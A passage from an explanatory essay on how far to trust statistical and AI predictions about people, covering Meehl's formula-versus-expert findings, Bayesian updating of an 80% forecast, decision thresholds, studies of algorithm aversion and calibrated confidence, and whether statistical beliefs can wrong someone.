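Razinsky (2023), in *Better than they know themselves?*, disputes the claim, often made by technology companies and journalists, that algorithms know, or soon will know, people better than they know themselves. Razinsky argues that the two kinds of knowledge are too different to be ranked in this way. People's understanding of themselves is partial and biased, but it is also part of being a person who cares about what happens to her, and no profile computed from data can take its place. Razinsky accepts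 that algorithms may outperform people's knowledge of themselves, so this difference gives Ruth no reason to reject a well-tested prediction about how often she will ring home.

### Attitudes that people can settle for themselves

People have the strongest case for answering a question about themselves without an algorithm when it concerns an attitude that responds to their reasons, such as an intention, a considered belief or a desire that depends on what they think is good about its object. Gertler notes that even agentialists accept that some beliefs and intentions do not respond to reasons, and that people may be able to know these only by observation. The case is weaker still for moods, habits and dispositions, since Ruth cannot find out whether she will be cheerful in February by thinking about whether it would be good to be cheerful then.

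| What Ruth asks about herself | Can she settle it by weighing reasons? | How she can use a well-tested prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shall I accept the job? | Yes | To make plans before she decides |
| Do I want to work in Oslo? | Largely | As a prompt to think again |
| Will I keep up my Norwegian lessons? | Partly | To decide what help she needs |
| Will I be irritable in the dark months? | Hardly at all | As evidence, like a doctor's forecast |

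Many attitudes are mixed. Doyle (2022) suggests in *Knowing Your Mind by Making Up Your Mind Without Changing Your Mind* that a realistic account of self-knowledge will have both active and passive elements. Ruth's wish to leave may come partly from her judgement of the work and partly from a restlessness that returns every spring. She can reconsider the judgement, but she may learn more reliably about the restlessness from a record of past springs than by asking herself in April how she feels.

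Where the first-person argument applies, it concerns what Ruth should do with the prediction and does not show that the prediction is inaccurate. She has good reason not to base her choice on the 80% figure. But if the system's record supports that figure, and neither the system nor the friend has told her what it is, the friend, who is not making the choice, can still be 80% confident that she will accept.

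## When to set one's own judgement against the prediction

The friend has known Ruth for years and may feel sure that the system is wrong about her. Psychologists have been comparing judgements like the friend's with the predictions of simple formulas for about a century, and the formulas have usually been at least as accurate.

### Formulas against experts

In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study of 3,000 offenders by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his crime, his sentence and his earlier offences, and counted how many favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also gave their opinions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl believe this was the first comparison of its kind (*Comparative Efficiency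 of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, 1996).

When the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in a 1954 book, about 20 studies had compared statistical predictions with those of experts. The statistical method was at least as accurate as the experts in all of them, after a correction to one study's figures. Grove later collected 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to job performance and violence. He treated the two methods as equal unless the difference was large enough to matter, for example 60% of cases right against 50%. The statistical method was more accurate in 64 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in 64. The experts' training and experience made little or no difference.

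In most of these studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. In 1943, for example, college counsellors read new students' test scores, school records, personality inventories and an eight-page form, interviewed each student, and then predicted their grades. A formula that used only an aptitude score and school grades did about as well for women and better for men.

The formulas succeed partly because they are consistent. Suppose that 80% of people with records exactly like Ruth's accept such an offer. A formula gives each of them 80%. An expert who sees only the same records might say 95% half the time and 65% the other half. These figures average 80%, but each is 15 points off, which adds 0.15², or 0.0225, to the expert's Brier score. To do better than the formula, an expert has to know something that distinguishes people with identical records.

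The philosophers Bishop and Trout turn the finding into a rule for forming beliefs, which holds that a well-tested formula is at least as reliable as an expert with the same evidence. They add that experts making important judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and use a formula that a bright eight-year-old could calculate.

The rule has limits. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives a new theoretical justification of Meehl's result, but points out that it requires a small set of possible outcomes and data that a machine can read. Whether Ruth will accept is a question that meets the first condition, but what she will do with her life is too open-ended. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) also makes clear that the comparison is between ways of combining information, not ways of gathering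 it. In a 1941 study of psychiatric patients, many of the "facts" in the winning formula were impressions that staff had formed and rated. The friend may therefore be a good observer of Ruth's mood even if he is poor at weighing it against her salary.

The good record of these formulas also doesn't show that a chatbot's estimate of 80% is reliable. If the chatbot's answer changes when someone rewords the question, it has the same weakness as an expert who judges the same case differently on different occasions.

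### The man with the broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the professor's doctor then mentions that his patient has just broken a leg, anyone should overrule the formula.

The broken leg is a good reason to depart from the formula because the formula does not include it, as broken legs are too rare to appear in the records. There is also no doubt that the leg is broken, and everyone knows without statistics how that affects a trip to the cinema.

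Most reasons people give for overruling a formula are much weaker. The friend may have noticed that Ruth sighed when she mentioned Oslo, that she has just bought a sofa or that she hates the cold. Everyone has peculiarities like these, and it is easy to make up a story in which one of them decides the matter. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in a 1989 article that clinicians who can overrule a formula find too many exceptions, so more of their corrections are wrong than right.

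Even someone with real insight can become less accurate by overriding a prediction. Suppose a system gives each of 100 people an 80% chance of accepting a job, and 80 accept. A recruiter who predicted that everyone would accept would be right 80 times. Instead, she picks out 20 people who seem reluctant to her and predicts that they will refuse. If she had picked at random, about 4 of the 20 would have refused, but 8 of the people she picked do. She is now right about those 8 but wrong about the other 12, whom she would otherwise have got right, so her total falls from 80 to 76.

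She changed the predictions too much. If she had lowered the 20 people's chances from 80% to 60%, their true rate of acceptance, the Brier score for the whole group would have improved from 0.16 to 0.152. Weak evidence justifies adjusting a probability a little, and only very strong evidence justifies reversing a confident prediction. People who often reverse predictions may not discover that this makes them less accurate, because hardly anyone records the cases they wrongly treated as exceptions.

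Grove and Meehl argue that somebody has to choose between the formula and the expert when they disagree about a person. This is their reply to professionals who say the dispute is needless because they use both methods. An alternative to choosing is to treat the expert's figure as one more input and let past cases determine its weight, which will be close to zero if the expert adds nothing. In the test on 70 American experiments, combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Mellers, Lu and McCoy, who review the continuing resistance to algorithms, suggest that people may object less to such hybrids than to an algorithm alone.

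### Combining the prediction with new evidence

Suppose the friend has adopted the system's estimate of 80% and then learns that Ruth has paid for a two-year evening course in her current town. He judges that people who will refuse a job abroad are 20 times as likely to pay for such a course as people who will accept one.

To see what he should now believe, imagine 1,000 people whom the system gives an 80% chance of accepting. If it is calibrated, about 800 will accept and 200 will refuse. Suppose 2% of those who will accept have paid for such a course, as have 40% of those who will refuse.

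| | Will accept | Will refuse |
|---|---|---|
| All people given 80% | 800 | 200 |
| Those who have paid for a course | 16 | 80 |

Of the 96 people who have paid, 16 will accept, which is about 17%. The friend can get the same answer faster by using odds. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that she will accept. The evidence is 20 times as likely if she will refuse as if she will accept, so the odds become 4 to 20, or 1 to 5, which is a probability of one in six.

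The same method shows how little weak evidence should move him.

| How many times likelier the evidence is if she will refuse | Chance that she accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 (it tells him nothing) | 80% |
| 1.5 | 73% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 20 | 17% |

If an AI predicts an 80% chance that someone will agree to a request, lowering that chance to even takes evidence that is four times as likely from a person who is going to refuse as from one who is going to agree. A sigh might be only 1.5 times as likely.

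This assumes that the system did not know about the course. If it did, lowering the figure to 17% would count the payment twice. In that case, the rest of Ruth's record must have pointed very strongly to Oslo, with odds of 80 to 1, because the odds were still 4 to 1 after the payment divided them by 20.

The system will often have had part of the friend's information. It may not have known about the course, but it may have known that Ruth had renewed her gym membership and her library card, which people who are staying also tend to do. The system's 80% then already reflects some of what he would infer from the course. He therefore needs to know how many times as common such payments are among refusers as among accepters when the system gave both groups an 80% chance of accepting. If they are 5 times as common rather than 20, her chance of accepting is 44%.

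To override the prediction, the friend therefore needs evidence that the system lacked. Interpreting the same salary, two refusals and knowledge of Norwegian differently isn't enough, because when experts and formulas have judged the same facts, the formulas have usually done at least as well. He can also correct the figure if the system's track record shows that its figures are usually too high or too low.

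If he cannot find out whether the system had information about the course, he has to allow for both possibilities. If he thinks they are equally likely, he should be about 48% confident that she will accept, halfway between 80% and 17%. The 80% prediction is itself some evidence that the system lacked the information, since a system that had it would seldom give such a high figure for somebody who had paid for two years of classes.

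He should also not put too much trust in the number 20, which he made up. Someone who judges many such cases, like a recruiter, can test how well she weighs evidence by writing down the system's figure and her adjusted one each time, then comparing their Brier scores after a few dozen outcomes. The friend has only Ruth's case, so he should instead check whether his conclusion holds with a lower number.

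### When to act

The change from 80% to 17% may not change what the friend does. He was considering a 50-euro advertisement for a new flatmate. It was worth placing if the chance of Ruth leaving was above 10%, so he should still place it.

In general, two mistakes are possible. Someone can act when the event is not going to happen (a false alarm) or fail to act when it is (a miss). If the probability of the event is p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and the expected cost of doing nothing is p times the cost of a miss. Acting is better when

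p > cost of false alarm / (cost of false alarm + cost of miss).

Here the cost of each mistake is how much worse off it leaves one than the right choice would have.

Suppose a system gives a patient a 20% chance of missing an appointment, and the hospital can make sure that he comes by sending a taxi for 30 euros. If he would have come anyway, the hospital wastes the 30 euros. If he misses a routine check, the hospital is 60 euros worse off than if it had sent the taxi. The threshold for sending one is therefore a 30/(30 + 60), or 33%, chance of a miss, so the hospital should not send it. Now suppose the same patient, on the same evidence, has a 20% chance of missing an operation, and an empty theatre would leave the hospital 3,000 euros worse off than sending the taxi. The threshold falls to 30/(30 + 3,000), or about 1%, so the hospital should send it.

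People who dispute a prediction may be disagreeing about which mistakes do more harm. The *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) found that doctors and formulas probably differ in diagnosis because they use different thresholds for calling a result positive. A doctor who calls more patients ill than a formula does will miss fewer diseases and raise more false alarms, even if the doctor estimates the probabilities no better or worse. Whether the doctor's threshold is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

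A person who thinks it would be terrible to miss a case therefore doesn't need to exaggerate its probability. A nurse who fears that a patient will harm himself can accept the system's estimate of 3% and still insist on watching him, because even a smaller risk would justify it. If she raised her own estimate to 50% to justify her caution, she would mislead anyone who used it for a different decision.

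### How people use predictions in practice

People often do not combine predictions with their own evidence in this way. Some abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants choose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, in tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. Participants who had seen the model forecast and err were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), Behzad, Gurney and colleagues call such aversion a major barrier to making full use of algorithms.

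An error is important evidence about a system with no track record. But if a system has been right in 800 of 1,000 cases, one more error lowers its success rate only from 80% to 79.9%.

Other people accept suggestions that they cannot make sense of. In *Sensemaking and AI*, di Prisco and Dello Russo (2026) gave 193 people four number puzzles. The first three had obvious answers based on rising sequences, but the researchers told half the participants that their third answer was wrong, whatever it was. On the fourth puzzle, 93 participants saw a suggestion from an AI tool that was supposedly 70% accurate. The suggestion did not fit any rising sequence, and nobody in the group without the tool came up with it.

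Of the 93 people, 27 adopted the suggestion, and 24 of these could not explain it. If the researchers had told people that they got the previous puzzle wrong, their odds of adopting the suggestion were three times as high, though with so few people the true ratio could be anywhere from just over 1 to about 8. People who saw the suggestion spent an average of 110 seconds on the puzzle, compared with 69 seconds for those who did not.

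Someone who has just learned that her method fails, and who has a tool that is right 70% of the time, has some reason to go with the tool even if she cannot explain its answer. IESEG's *Are we more likely to believe AI when it is wrong?* reports a more worrying finding from the same research, that blind reliance was even stronger when the output was clearly wrong or absurd. Participants who had lost confidence stopped working on the puzzle and tried to work out what the AI might have meant. The school, where di Prisco teaches, adds that people are most likely to lose confidence in unusual situations, where an AI is also more likely to be wrong.

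A common proposal is for AI systems to display how confident they are. The Stanford professor Herb Lin told a US defence meeting in 2019 that every AI application should do so, according to VentureBeat's *Confidence, uncertainty, and trust in AI affect how humans make decisions*. In 2020 Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy found that displayed confidence helped people judge when to trust a model, but that this was not enough to improve the decisions they made with it. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, who summarise this result in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), note that it also matters whether the person knows things the model doesn't that can make up for its errors.

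Behzad and colleagues did find an improvement. They asked 272 Americans to judge from census facts whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000, with a bonus for accuracy. Each group received a different kind of help from a model that classified 32 of the 40 correctly.

| Help from the model | Share of judgements that were right |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Its prediction | 79.0% |
| Its prediction, and the fact that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
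| Its prediction and its confidence in each case | 82.5% |
| Its prediction and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |
| The model alone | 80.0% |

People who saw only the prediction did slightly worse than they would have by copying it every time. Those who also saw the model's confidence got about one more person in 40 right than the model did. This advantage over the model is less certain, because the researchers tested both groups' scores only against those of unaided people.

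Showing the model's confidence also did some harm. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the model's confidence was suitably low in four of its eight errors and too high in the other four. People who saw the confidence followed the wrong predictions less often when it was low, and more often when it was too high, than people who saw only the prediction. The value of showing confidence therefore depends, at least in principle, on how well calibrated it is.

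Nizri and colleagues tested whether calibration changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 people saw a system's predicted chance of rain on each of 20 days and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers and could earn small bonuses for good decisions. Each participant saw one of five versions of the system. Calibration cut the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the outcomes occurred from 9 points to 1 for rain, and from 6 points to 1 for loans.

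Participants did not trust the calibrated version more, and their decisions did not follow its figures noticeably more closely. This is unsurprising, because nobody could detect a 9-point error from 20 days of weather. The researchers measured how closely people followed the figures, not how good their decisions were. A landlord who follows a calibrated system and an overconfident one equally closely will still lose more money with the overconfident one.

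A different change did lead participants' decisions to follow the system's figures more closely in both experiments, although participants still did not say that they trusted the system more. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. Under the formula Nizri and colleagues used, people told 90% act as if the chance were about 79%, and people told 10% act as if it were about 17%. The researchers therefore made the calibrated figures more extreme before showing them, to cancel this tendency.

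Part of this gain may come from the display itself, since it is easier to respond consistently to figures that are further apart. But the displayed figure is no longer a probability that anyone should believe, so the friend could not combine it with what he knows about the evening course or compare it with a threshold. He would do better to see the true 80% and remember that he is likely to treat it as lower.

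The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis that Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI system. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. When the person was better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

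A person who is better at a task can probably tell more easily when the AI's advice is wrong. Someone who is worse at it will often override good advice, as the recruiter did. The systems in these experiments are older than today's, and better ones will more often outperform the person using them, so careless overrides will do more harm.

### An objection to calibrated trust

Researchers usually describe the goal as calibrated trust, which means relying on a system as much as it deserves. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that this goal suits only well-defined problems. They imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in the fog with a storm approaching. An AI tool correctly says that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the tool was well placed, but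 this does not tell us whether she decided well.

Trust can be calibrated only if someone can tell which outputs were correct, the user's goals stay the same, and the options are known. Many real decisions meet none of these conditions. The hiker could have waited, turned back or asked someone more experienced, but asking a tool for the shortest path drew her attention away from these options. People also form preferences while deciding, and the AI may influence those preferences. Benk and Sokol add that experiments hide these problems by giving participants a fixed question with a known answer, as the studies of rain, loans and incomes did.

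Defenders of the idea can reply that it needs a more exact definition. Benk and Sokol discuss work by Guo and colleagues, who compare people's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and known goals. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only after someone has decided what the goals are, which is often the hardest part.

They are right about decisions, but their objection is weaker against calibrated belief. The question of whether the left path is shorter has an answer, and the hiker was right to believe the tool about it. Her mistake was to treat that answer as settling which path to take. Similarly, Ruth will either accept or refuse within a month, so it makes sense to ask whether 80% is the right credence, even if the friend hasn't worked out what he wants from his living arrangements or thought of asking the landlord for more time. The objection is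 much stronger for predictions about what Ruth would want on reflection, because there may be no right answer to calibrate trust against.

### Whether a statistical belief can wrong someone

Some philosophers object on moral grounds to adopting the system's figure. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), Rima Basu discusses someone who infers from a diner's race that the diner will tip badly. Basu holds that this person wrongs the diner even if statistics support the belief and the diner does leave a small tip. We care what others believe about us as well as how they treat us, and on her view moral rules apply to beliefs too, so good evidence is not a complete defence.

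The usual answer is that an accurate belief wrongs no one. It is wrong for a waiter to give the diner slow service, which may even cause the small tip he expects. If he exaggerates what the statistics show, the diner can fairly resent the error. But if he does neither, it is hard to say what the diner has lost. Refusing to believe the statistics can also hurt people, since a hospital that doesn't believe patients without cars miss more appointments has no reason to send them taxis.

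This answer works better for credences than for beliefs. A waiter who believes that a diner will tip badly has stopped treating him as someone who might be different, whereas a waiter with a credence of 0.6 still sees a 40% chance that he is. The philosopher Sarah Moss has argued that we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to the statistics. Someone who holds a calibrated credence, and does not round it up to certainty, can fulfil this duty without believing anything inaccurate.

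Basu's case still shows that the diner can ask for more than accuracy on average. A prediction based on his race alone may be calibrated, but so may one based on his age, or on his years of tipping well as a regular. A waiter who knows the man's past tips and goes by his race anyway is ignoring better evidence, and the diner has a legitimate complaint even if the tip turns out to be small. When better evidence is easy to get, and the prediction is insulting or has high stakes for the person concerned, there is a moral reason to look for that evidence before settling on any prediction.

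Ruth could therefore reasonably complain if the friend relied on the 80% figure and gave her room away without asking her. She would have much less reason to complain if he only thought it likely that she would go, especially if he was ready to change his mind when she told him about the evening course.
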